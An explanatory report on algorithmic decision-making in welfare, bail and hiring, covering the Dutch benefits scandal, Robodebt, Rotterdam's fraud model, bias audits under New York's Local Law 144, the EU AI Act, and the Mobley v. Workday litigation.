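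Anyone labelled a fraudster was also presumed to have acted deliberately or with gross negligence if they had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000. These people could not repay in instalments. Poorer families often owed the most, because the state had paid up to 96% of their childcare costs. The authority also had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to pursue weak cases.

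The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights compared how often people of foreign and Dutch descent were affected at different steps. An account published by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, gives the results as odds ratios. An odds ratio is one group's odds of an event divided by the other group's, so 1 means no difference.

| Step | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection by the risk model | 8.39 | 5.74 |
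| Selection by a rule for high allowances and high risk | 5.60 | 3.52 |
| Investigation under CAF, an anti-fraud programme | 16.10 | Programme ended |
| Label of intent or gross negligence | 6.99 | 5.08 |
| Entry on a blacklist | 5.25 | 3.90 |

If the model selected 2% of people of Dutch descent in 2014, an odds ratio of 8.39 means it selected about 14.6% of people of foreign descent. The ratio for CAF was nearly twice as high, so that step treated people even more unequally than the model did. These figures don't adjust for differences such as income, and the same person could appear at several steps, so they can't show exactly how much of the harm the model caused.

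Fixing either fault alone would still have left some families harmed. If the model had not used nationality, a family the authority picked at random could still have lost €12,000 over a signature. If repayments had been proportionate, the model would still have discriminated, but most of the families it wrongly selected would have faced extra checks and delayed payments instead of ruin. Amnesty International itself describes the model as a small but important part of the scandal.

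A second parliamentary inquiry, which reported in February 2024, also looked well beyond the software. According to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*, the inquiry found that the cabinet and parliament had fallen short, the agencies had acted unlawfully, and the courts had failed to protect people. The committee warned that the underlying patterns were still there.

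### Redress that created new problems

The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused. In June 2026, NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reported the newspaper NRC's finding that at least 20,000 people who received compensation were not victims. At €30,000 each, that is at least €600 million. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) adds that senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings, that the mistakes delayed help for the real victims, and that nobody will have to repay the money.

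Some parents are still waiting for further compensation. One foundation that handles these claims completes about 300 a month but needs to complete at least 675 a month to meet the government's target for the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). The cost to the state may also rise. In parliamentary questions, van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, cite a November ruling that the state is liable for harm to the children of an affected parent.

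### Robodebt's false debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme caused similar harm without any machine learning. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme describes a 2015 budget measure to recover supposed welfare overpayments going back to 2010–11. The scheme relied heavily on income averaging, which spread a person's annual income evenly over the year, although their entitlement depended on what they earned each fortnight.

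Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Averaging makes it look as if she earned A$500 in every fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$300, the calculation shows an overpayment of A$100 a fortnight, or A$1,300 in total, although she owes nothing. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the Commission, points out in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation, that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

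The Robodebt scheme ran until November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, as ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme ‘cruel and crude’* reports. The Commission called it "neither fair nor legal", in a passage that Prime Minister Albanese quotes in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

The scheme failed because its tool used an annual figure to estimate earnings in individual fortnights, and its policy turned those estimates into debts. The department could have used averaging to decide whose payslips to ask for, and raised no debt without them. Our student would then have had to find some old paperwork, but would not have received a false bill. A better algorithm could not have fixed the scheme while the department lacked data on fortnightly earnings and was willing to demand money without it. A standard test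 of impact ratios by race or sex might also have missed the problem, since the people most at risk were those with irregular earnings.

The Commission thought a compensation scheme would be too complex and preferred higher welfare payments for everyone, according to SBS. But in September 2025 the government agreed to pay A$475 million to settle a class action.

### Rotterdam's untested model

Rotterdam used machine learning from 2017 to 2021 to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and its code. The model had 315 inputs, including age, sex, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people a year. Investigators visited some of them at home and reportedly counted the toothbrushes.

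The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run the code its own programmers wrote to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. It also said it suspended the model after internal assessments found similar bias that it could not remove. Both statements can be true if the assessments used another method, but the city had used the model for about four years before suspending it.

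The journalists ran paired tests on the training records, which the city had not done. People with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as the same people with good Dutch, and women were 1.25 times as likely as men. When the journalists combined several characteristics, they found that a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man. They didn't have the results of the investigations, so they could not compare error rates between groups.

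The model was not very useful either. Rotterdam's own evaluation found that it was only 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. Random checks found that about 21% of recipients had broken a rule, whether or not they meant to. If the model found half as many again, these would be the results of 1,000 investigations:

| | Random selection | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking found | 210 | 315 |
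| People investigated for nothing | 790 | 685 |

The model would spare 105 people a needless investigation. But it concentrated needless investigations on people with poor Dutch, parents and the young, whereas random selection spreads them across all recipients. The model also had little data on which to judge young people. Age was its most important input, but its training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. To decide whether sparing 105 people justified using the model, the city needed to know who would bear the burden, which it could have learned from the unused test.

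### Why governments cancel systems

Rotterdam's system is one of many that governments have abandoned. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) identified 61 automated systems that public bodies in Australia, New Zealand, Europe and North America had cancelled or paused. The most common reason was doubt about whether the system worked. Protests, critical press coverage and legal action also contributed, often in combination.

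A newer collection, Johnson, Moharana and colleagues' *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), examines 40 cases in which organisations gave up an algorithm because of actual or possible harm. It traces a common path from someone discovering the harm, through publicity and negotiation, to the decision to stop. It is not an update of the earlier count, because it includes different kinds of organisation and addresses a different question. Neither collection shows what share of systems fail, because nobody knows how many systems governments use.

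Doubts about effectiveness were prominent, and if many systems did not do their job, an agency that checked this first could have avoided some of the harm without settling any dispute about fairness measures. Rotterdam, for example, had accuracy figures it could have used for this check.

### The argument against predicting people's futures

Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan (2023) think such failures are more than bad luck. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, they discuss systems that make decisions about individuals based on machine-learning predictions of what will happen to them. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, chose eight important uses as case studies, and found that the same objections applied to all eight.

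Some of the objections are familiar, such as poor proxies, training data that doesn't match the people being scored, unequal performance between groups, and people changing their behaviour to get a better score. People may also have no practical way to contest a prediction.

Two other objections challenge the whole idea. One is that even a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A model might correctly predict that a defendant will miss court, but not that the reason will be forgetfulness. Jailing him would prevent the absence, but a text reminder might too. Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020) found that text reminders reduced missed court dates by 21% among people with summonses for minor offences in New York.

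Many events in people's lives are also hard to predict. In a competition described by Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), 160 teams used thousands of details about children and their families to predict results such as school grades at 15. The best entries were only slightly better than a simple model with four inputs. More powerful AI might do better with richer records, but it cannot recover information that nobody collected, such as a future illness.

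*Against Predictive Optimization* concludes that developers should have to show that their tools aren't harmful, rather than critics having to show that they are. That is reasonable when a mistake can put someone in jail. It is a weaker argument for keeping the old system, because most of the objections also apply to human decision-makers. A judge who sets bail is also predicting the future, often from less information and with no record of past accuracy. The argument also applies less directly to fraud checks such as Rotterdam's, which estimate whether someone has already broken a rule, because an investigation can confirm or refute the estimate.

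### Better predictions or more help

Even accurate predictions may do little to improve outcomes. Wisconsin's schools use an early warning system that estimates each pupil's risk of dropping out. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied nearly a decade of its data and found that it ranked pupils accurately by risk. Their best estimate was that the system had raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but they could not rule out that it had no effect.

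They also argue that schools and districts could be targeted just as efficiently without individual scores, because so much of the risk depends on where pupils go to school. Suppose 40 of 100 pupils at one school will drop out, and five of 100 at another. Extra staff for the whole first school would reach 40 of the 45 future dropouts without labelling any child as a likely failure. The plan would miss the five at the other school and spend money on 60 pupils who would have graduated anyway. It therefore suits help that is cheap to offer widely better than it suits expensive individual tutoring.

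Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) ask when an agency should pay for better predictions and when it should help more people. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* measures success by the share of the neediest people a programme reaches, and compares what the agency would gain from each option:

ratio = gain from more places / gain from better predictions

Suppose a job centre has 100 coaching places for 1,000 jobseekers, and wants to reach the 100 who will be out of work longest. With its present model, 30 of those 100 get places. A better model would raise that to 35, while keeping the present model and adding 50 places would raise it to 42. The extra places would therefore reach 12 more people, compared with 5 more for the better model, so they are better value if they cost less than 2.4 times as much.

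"The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off" uses mathematical models and data on German jobseekers. It finds that improving predictions is worth most when an agency knows almost nothing about who needs help, or when its predictions are already nearly perfect. In between, an agency that can help only a few people will often do better to increase that number than to improve its predictions. The comparison assumes that the help works. It also depends on when the costs arise, since an agency may pay for a model once but must pay its coaches every year.

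Adding places also has an advantage for fairness, because a larger programme can help more people without taking a place from anyone, while a better model moves help from some people to others. But if the budget is fixed, someone still has to choose who gets a place, and the agency has to compare the model with the method it would otherwise use.

### The case for using the tool

The alternative to an algorithm is usually a person, and people's decisions can be worse. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied bail decisions in New York City, where judges are supposed to consider whether a defendant will return to court. They trained a model on past cases and compared strict and lenient judges to address the problem of selective labels, which arises because only released defendants can fail to return.

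In one simulation, an algorithm could have reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed dates. Either option could also have reduced racial disparities. In a city that jails 10,000 defendants before trial, the second option could keep up to 4,190 of them out of jail. If the city rejected the tool, those people would be jailed without knowing that it could have kept them out.

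The same reasoning applies to welfare, as Amsterdam's biased caseworkers show, and to child protection. If the apparent fall in injuries in the Colorado trial was real, a county that refuses such a tool may be leaving children in danger.

An algorithm can also be easier to inspect than a caseworker. Journalists could run the same person through Rotterdam's model twice, once as a man and once as a woman, and see how the score changed. Caseworkers may not know the real reasons for their own decisions. When an inspection finds bias, the city can change one model more easily than the habits of hundreds of staff.

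Later research has weakened the bail result but not overturned it. Judges in Kentucky and Wisconsin often did not follow their tools' recommendations, so a simulation in which the algorithm decides is likely to overstate what a court would gain. Judges may also have aims other than the one the tool serves, as they did in Virginia.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull tested a machine learning model on New York cases in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2021). Although race was not an input, the model recommended release for white defendants at a rate 8 percentage points higher than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. In separate work, they attributed about two-thirds of the racial gap in judges' own release decisions to discrimination. A court that rejects the model to avoid discrimination would therefore still rely on decisions affected by it.

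The gains also depend on the tool being better than the people it replaces. New York's simulated algorithm may have been, but Rotterdam's model was only modestly better than chance, and Robodebt was worse than asking for payslips. Inspecting a tool also requires access. GIJN's *How We Did It* recounts that Denmark's welfare agency refused Amnesty International's request for a joint audit of its fraud algorithms. The agency said it held no demographic data on the results, and it overwrites its records of high-risk cases, so it could not check who had been flagged in the past even if it were willing.

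### Why failures dominate the record

Case histories make failure look more common than it is, because inquiries and newspapers rarely cover tools that work well, such as one that sends benefit payments to the right people or flags men and women equally. Case histories are also poor evidence about alternatives, because nobody holds an inquiry into the harm that an unused tool might have prevented.

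Some failures also stay hidden. France's social security agency told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias, so the lack of a French finding is not evidence that the model was fair or unfair. People who wrongly lose a benefit may blame themselves or give up before anyone notices a pattern. The record could therefore make harm from these systems look more or less common than it is.

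This matters for proposals to ban whole types of system. University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a subcommittee of the Dutch State Commission against discrimination and racism called for an end to the government's current data-driven profiling. One of the subcommittee's examples, described in Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*, is a student finance agency whose fraud checks disproportionately targeted students with a migration background. Such cases are good grounds for stopping untested systems, but they cannot show that officials deciding on their own would be fairer, and the evidence from the 6,047 Ghanaian applicants is a reason to doubt it.

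A government could test a tool by introducing it in some randomly chosen offices first, while other offices continued as before or selected people for investigation at random. It would need to record who was selected, what investigators found and what happened to those people afterwards. It would also have to publish the results when the tool worked, which would begin to balance the evidence from inquiries and cancelled systems.

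## What the law requires at each stage, and what required audits have found

Few laws require an organisation to compare an AI system with the alternatives before relying on it. AI laws more often require vendors and deployers to document their systems, check them for bias or tell people about them. Older laws against discrimination also apply, and people can sue under them over a system's results.

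### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Apart from a few bans, its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in recruitment, education, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Most of the duties fall on the vendor, or "provider" in the Act's terms.

| Stage | Main duties | Who has them |
|---|---|---|
| Data fairness | Examine the data for bias that could lead to discrimination. Use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors | Vendor; deployer for any input data it controls |
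| Design fairness | Record design choices and what the data are assumed to measure. Identify and reduce foreseeable risks to people's rights | Vendor |
| Outcome fairness | Test against measures and thresholds set in advance, and monitor the system after release | Vendor, with help from the deployer |
| Implementation fairness | Make the system possible to oversee and override. Assign trained staff with the authority to do so. Assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use | Vendor for the design; deployer for the staff; some deployers for the assessment |

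If these rules had applied to the American care-management tool, its manufacturer would have had to document that it was using cost to measure need. That might have led someone to question the choice, but the Act wouldn't have required anyone to approve it.

The Act also doesn't say how large a gap between groups is acceptable. Galdón-Clavell notes that neither EU nor Spanish law has a numerical equivalent of the four-fifths rule. A vendor that sets a lenient threshold will pass its own test unless a regulator decides the threshold was unsuitable. For hiring tools and most other high-risk systems, the vendor certifies its own compliance, with no outside auditor.

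To check for bias, a vendor may need to know people's ethnicity or health, which EU data protection law treats as sensitive. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 lets vendors of high-risk systems use such data, under strict safeguards, to find and correct bias if other data would not be enough. Vendors may still lack the data because people never provided it, as with the race details missing from the pymetrics records.

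The rules on human oversight require vendors to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. The University of Washington hiring experiment suggests that awareness won't always be enough, because a recruiter could check each recommendation, comply with the Act and still pass on the system's bias.

The assessment of fundamental rights is the closest the Act comes to regulating the decision to deploy. It applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and users of credit-scoring and some insurance systems. A city council would have to carry one out before using a high-risk recruitment tool, but a supermarket would not. The deployer must describe who might be harmed and how they could complain, but doesn't have to show that the system is better than caseworkers or random selection.

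Fixed rules written entirely by people fall outside the Act's definition of AI. Robodebt's income averaging would therefore probably have escaped it.

### A delay until December 2027

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the EU's institutions agreed to postpone them as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems in areas such as employment, education and migration. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, ministers and the European Parliament formally adopted the change in June, and the rules will apply to high-risk AI built into products from 2 August 2028.

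There is therefore no evidence yet on how well these duties work. Existing laws apply in the meantime and can stop a system. Galdón-Clavell gives the example of SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, which the District Court of The Hague found unlawful in 2020. The court based its decision on the right to private life, so nobody had to prove that SyRI flagged one group more than another.

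### Britain's equality duty

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, but its public bodies have a Public Sector Equality Duty under the Equality Act 2010. They must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. A public body can breach this duty by failing to investigate, even if nobody proves that it discriminated.

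In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that the police had not done enough to find out whether their live facial recognition software was biased. The force had used the software to look for wanted people in public places. The court had no clear evidence of bias, but it held that the police still had their own duty to investigate, even though the vendor kept its training data confidential. Having an officer review each match was not enough, because people also make mistakes when identifying faces.

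A British council in Barcelona Activa's position therefore couldn't simply accept a vendor's refusal to say whether it had tested its product. The ruling applies most directly to implementation, including the decision to deploy, but a council can't do the necessary checks without asking about data and outcomes too. The duty doesn't guarantee a fair result, because a council could investigate properly, find a gap and still decide to continue. Someone would then have to challenge the council for discrimination. Private employers don't have the duty unless they are carrying out public functions.

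### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 goes further than EU or British law by requiring an independent audit with published figures. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have them audited every year, post a summary and notify candidates. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool, though the published figure would be useful evidence for anyone who wanted to sue.

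Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found posted audits for only 18, or about 5%. It is hard to tell how many of the others broke the law, because a tool is covered only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer that hasn't posted an audit may be ignoring the law, may have no such tool, or may have concluded that its recruiters' opinions count for more than the score. An outsider can't tell which employers are covered, although Galdón-Clavell describes the 5% as a share of covered employers.

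Researchers have since found more audits to study, and Gerchick and colleagues (2025) examined 116. But a collection of published audits is a poor guide to hiring tools in general. Galdón-Clavell cites a finding from Wright and colleagues that 96% of published audits reported passing ratios. Suppose 1,000 employers use covered tools, and 400 of the tools would fail the four-fifths rule. If 48 of the 600 employers with passing tools post their audits, and only 2 of the 400 with failing ones do, these would be the results:

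Employers with a posted audit: 50 ÷ 1,000 = 5%.

Posted audits that pass: 48 ÷ 50 = 96%.

Both figures match the reported ones, even though 40% of the tools fail. The true share could be much lower, but the published audits are not enough to determine it.

Enforcement has been weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city department that enforces the law. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints, a poor way to find violations because applicants often don't know that a tool assessed them.

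### What the required figures leave out

The city's method of calculating impact ratios can hide a gap even when the employer and auditor follow it correctly. When a tool produces scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and 100 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. But the employer interviews only the 40 people with the highest scores, of whom 28 are men and 12 are women:

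Interview rates: men 28 ÷ 200 = 14%; women 12 ÷ 200 = 6%.

Impact ratio for women: 6% ÷ 14% = 0.43.

Auditors may also leave out any racial or ethnic category that makes up less than 2% of the data. In a pool of 10,000 applicants, that could mean leaving out 150 Native Americans. If the tool selected 30% of them and 50% of everyone else, the gap would almost certainly not be due to chance (z ≈ 4.9), but it would not have to appear in the published audit.

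The law doesn't require figures for age or disability. The largest bias in the recent paired tests was against older applicants, so a tool could get good audit results and still treat them badly. Auditors may also combine data from several employers, which can hide disparities in individual jobs, as the pymetrics records showed.

Galdón-Clavell objects that the New York law covers the tool but not the rest of the hiring process. In Barcelona, staff chose the search words and the shortlist, so an audit of the software alone would have missed much of what affected women's chances. An audit under the New York law mainly provides evidence about the tool's outputs. It doesn't show whether the labels were biased, whether the target was sensible or what recruiters did with the scores.

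Even so, without the required audits, applicants would have no figures. A low ratio from one employer's own data gives lawyers, journalists and the employer a reason to investigate, but a high ratio is much weaker evidence that the tool is fair.

### Colorado's change of approach

In 2024 Colorado passed an AI act that would have required vendors and deployers to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The state replaced it before it took effect, so the requirement was never tested. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

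The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing and healthcare. Deployers must tell people before using such a tool. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer must explain the tool's part in it and offer a meaningful review by a human. Vendors must give deployers information about the training data, the tool's limits and how to monitor it, the kind of information that TalentClue withheld in Barcelona.

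These rights help most when a mistake is visible in one person's case. If the shortlisting tool misread a woman's employment dates, a reviewer could correct them. But if it shortlisted 30% of men and 21% of women, a rejected woman might be told only that her score was too low. She would have no way of knowing that other women had done badly too, and the reviewer might not know either.

Colorado's existing discrimination laws still apply to these tools. DLA Piper says that the new law divides liability between vendors and deployers by their share of the fault, and that neither can shift its share to the other by contract. However, only the state's attorney general can enforce the new law, and must sometimes give a firm the chance to correct a violation first. The law also excludes technology used to prevent fraud, so a model like Rotterdam's might be exempt, even though the law otherwise covers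 decisions about public benefits.

California's rules start on the same day but cover only tools that substantially replace human decision-making. An employer whose recruiters read every application alongside a score might fall under Colorado's rules but not California's.

### The dispute over disparate impact

New York's figures matter partly because American law has held employers responsible for unequal effects since *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. Duke Power required workers to have a high school education or pass an intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well, and both excluded Black people more often than white people. The Supreme Court ruled that this violated Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment, even if the company did not intend to discriminate. Congress wrote the principle into the statute in 1991.

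A case over the shortlisting tool would have three steps:

1. The rejected women show that the tool causes a significant disparity.
2. The employer shows that the tool is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If it succeeds, the women can still win by showing that it refused a workable alternative with a smaller disparity.

In June 2026 the US Justice Department challenged the usual interpretation of these steps. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) starts from the view that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal results. It argues that because nearly every way of selecting workers affects some groups more than others, employers who can be liable for those effects whatever their intentions will make decisions by race to avoid being sued. It also argues that the government may not pressure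 employers into doing what the Constitution forbids the government itself to do.

The main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). White firefighters in New Haven did better than others on a promotion exam, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court ruled that discarding the results was itself discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a lawsuit.

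The Office of Legal Counsel concludes that disparate-impact law should serve only to uncover likely intentional discrimination. It would keep the three steps but make them much harder for applicants:

| Step | Usual interpretation | Justice Department's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Applicants link a significant disparity to a particular practice | The same, with specific facts about the cause from the start of the case |
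| Justification | The employer shows, for example, that the practice predicts who will do the job well | The practice is reasonable or useful; aptitude tests and background checks are presumed to be job-related |
| Alternative | It would meet the employer's needs with less disparity | It must be equally effective, including on cost, and reasonable doubt favours the employer |

The difference would matter for a tool such as pymetrics, which selected people who resembled current employees. Under the usual interpretation, an employer would need evidence that the resemblance predicted good work, but under the new one, a plausible connection might be enough. The investigators at Upstart found a lending model with a smaller racial gap that was somewhat less accurate. An employer offered a similar hiring model could reject it on the grounds that its effectiveness was debatable.

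### The case for disparate-impact law

The National Women's Law Center's *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion* (2026) points out that a statistical disparity alone does not make an employer liable, because the employer can justify its practice. The Justice Department uses "effects alone" to mean liability without likely intent, while its critics use it to mean liability without the chance to justify a practice, which the law has never imposed.

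The National Women's Law Center also argues that everyone benefits when employers drop a pointless requirement. Refusing to hire people with bad credit may exclude more women and people of colour, but ending that policy would help a white man who once missed a student loan payment too.

A group of former EEOC leaders published a longer rebuttal, which Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises. They argue that Title VII has always covered practices that tend to deprive people of opportunities, whatever the motive. They add that the Justice Department relied on an opinion by Justice Scalia in *Ricci* that no other justice joined, and that it produced no evidence that the law pushes employers into decisions based on race. They warn that employers could use AI tools without checking that the tools measure anything relevant to the job.

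The worry about incentives is reasonable, because an employer that cares only about reaching 0.80 could adjust its scores by race and pass over better-qualified people. But requiring evidence that a test predicts performance doesn't create that incentive, since an employer can provide the evidence without considering anyone's race. A legal test based on intent is also weak for machine learning, because a model can learn a disparity that nobody intended, as the care-management tool showed.

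The Justice Department's position also makes it risky to look for a fairer model. The Office of Legal Counsel says that even a neutral change counts as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Yet applicants must produce a less unequal alternative to win their case, and an employer that adopted it because it was less unequal might face discrimination claims from others. In *Ricci*, the court said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. On that reasoning, comparing models before release is safer than changing the results after applicants have received their scores.

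### What has changed in practice

The opinion has not changed the statute. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* explains that the opinion binds only the EEOC, which requested it. The Justice Department says businesses can now use tests related to job performance without fear of violating Title VII merely because groups get different results. That overstates businesses' protection, because applicants can still sue and courts can still apply the usual interpretation.

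An executive order of April 2025 had already directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority (Chang, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop the disparate-impact theory. Applicants therefore have to rely more on private lawsuits and on the states, some of which have been strengthening their own rules.

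The guidelines containing the four-fifths rule may soon be withdrawn too. By late October 2026 the White House was reviewing the EEOC's plan to withdraw them. According to the law firm Ogletree, the government's regulatory agenda projected final action in November and an effective date in January 2027. The National Law Review quotes the EEOC as saying that withdrawal would not affect how other agencies use the guidelines. Title VII doesn't contain the four-fifths rule, so an applicant could still use a low ratio or a significance test as evidence of a disparity.

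Investigators may also lose a source of data. Since 1966 the EEOC has required companies with at least 100 employees to report the race and sex of their workforce every year. *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026) reports that the agency voted 2–1 in July to propose ending this requirement. EEOC chair Andrea Lucas argued that the reports may encourage stereotyping and discrimination. Critics replied that the agency needs the reports to find patterns of discrimination. The reports don't cover rejected applicants, so they can't show whether a hiring tool is fair, but investigators can use them to find companies with an unusual workforce and examine those more closely.

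### Mobley v. Workday

The most important American case about vendors is still undecided. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and was rejected every time, once at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after applying. That timing, if accurate, suggests that a computer rejected him, but not that it discriminated.

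Workday argued that the laws didn't cover it because it was not the employer. In April 2024 the EEOC supported Mobley on this point (Cooley, *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability*, 2024). That July the federal district court let the disparate-impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. Under that theory, an employer that uses software to recommend or reject applicants has delegated part of its traditional job, and the company that runs the software can be liable for how it does that job. According to the National Law Review, the court said that treating software differently from human decision-makers "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

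The court rejected two of Mobley's other arguments, that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated intentionally. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* explains that rejecting the first argument didn't undermine the agent theory, because an employment agency is liable for failing to refer people to employers, whereas an agent can be liable for carrying out the employer's own functions, such as hiring. A vendor that only stores applications or sorts them according to an employer's simple instructions would be harder to sue as an agent.

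In 2025 Judge Rita Lin gave preliminary approval for Mobley's age claim against Workday to proceed as a nationwide collective action. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* says the ruling lets Mobley represent people aged 40 or over who were turned down through Workday's platforms and choose to join. The judge found their claims similar enough to handle together for now, but did not decide whether the software discriminated against them.

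HR Dive reports that Workday also argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination act doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts agree, but the district court hearing Mobley's case took the opposite view in 2017. The June opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel doesn't help Workday with this argument because it expressly doesn't address age claims.

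The latest ruling, also in June 2026, concerned disability. According to FMG Law, the court let Mobley pursue the allegation that the software relies on proxies such as gaps in employment, which may be linked to illness. A company that never asks about disability could therefore still face a claim over how its software uses other details on a résumé. The court has not decided whether Workday's tools use gaps in this way.

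If the case continues, Workday may have to hand over evidence about its models and their results that neither New York's audits nor Colorado's explanations would provide. Pymetrics voluntarily gave such evidence to the researchers who studied it. A court can order a vendor to produce it, but usually only after applicants have lost their chance at the job, and the court may keep the evidence confidential.
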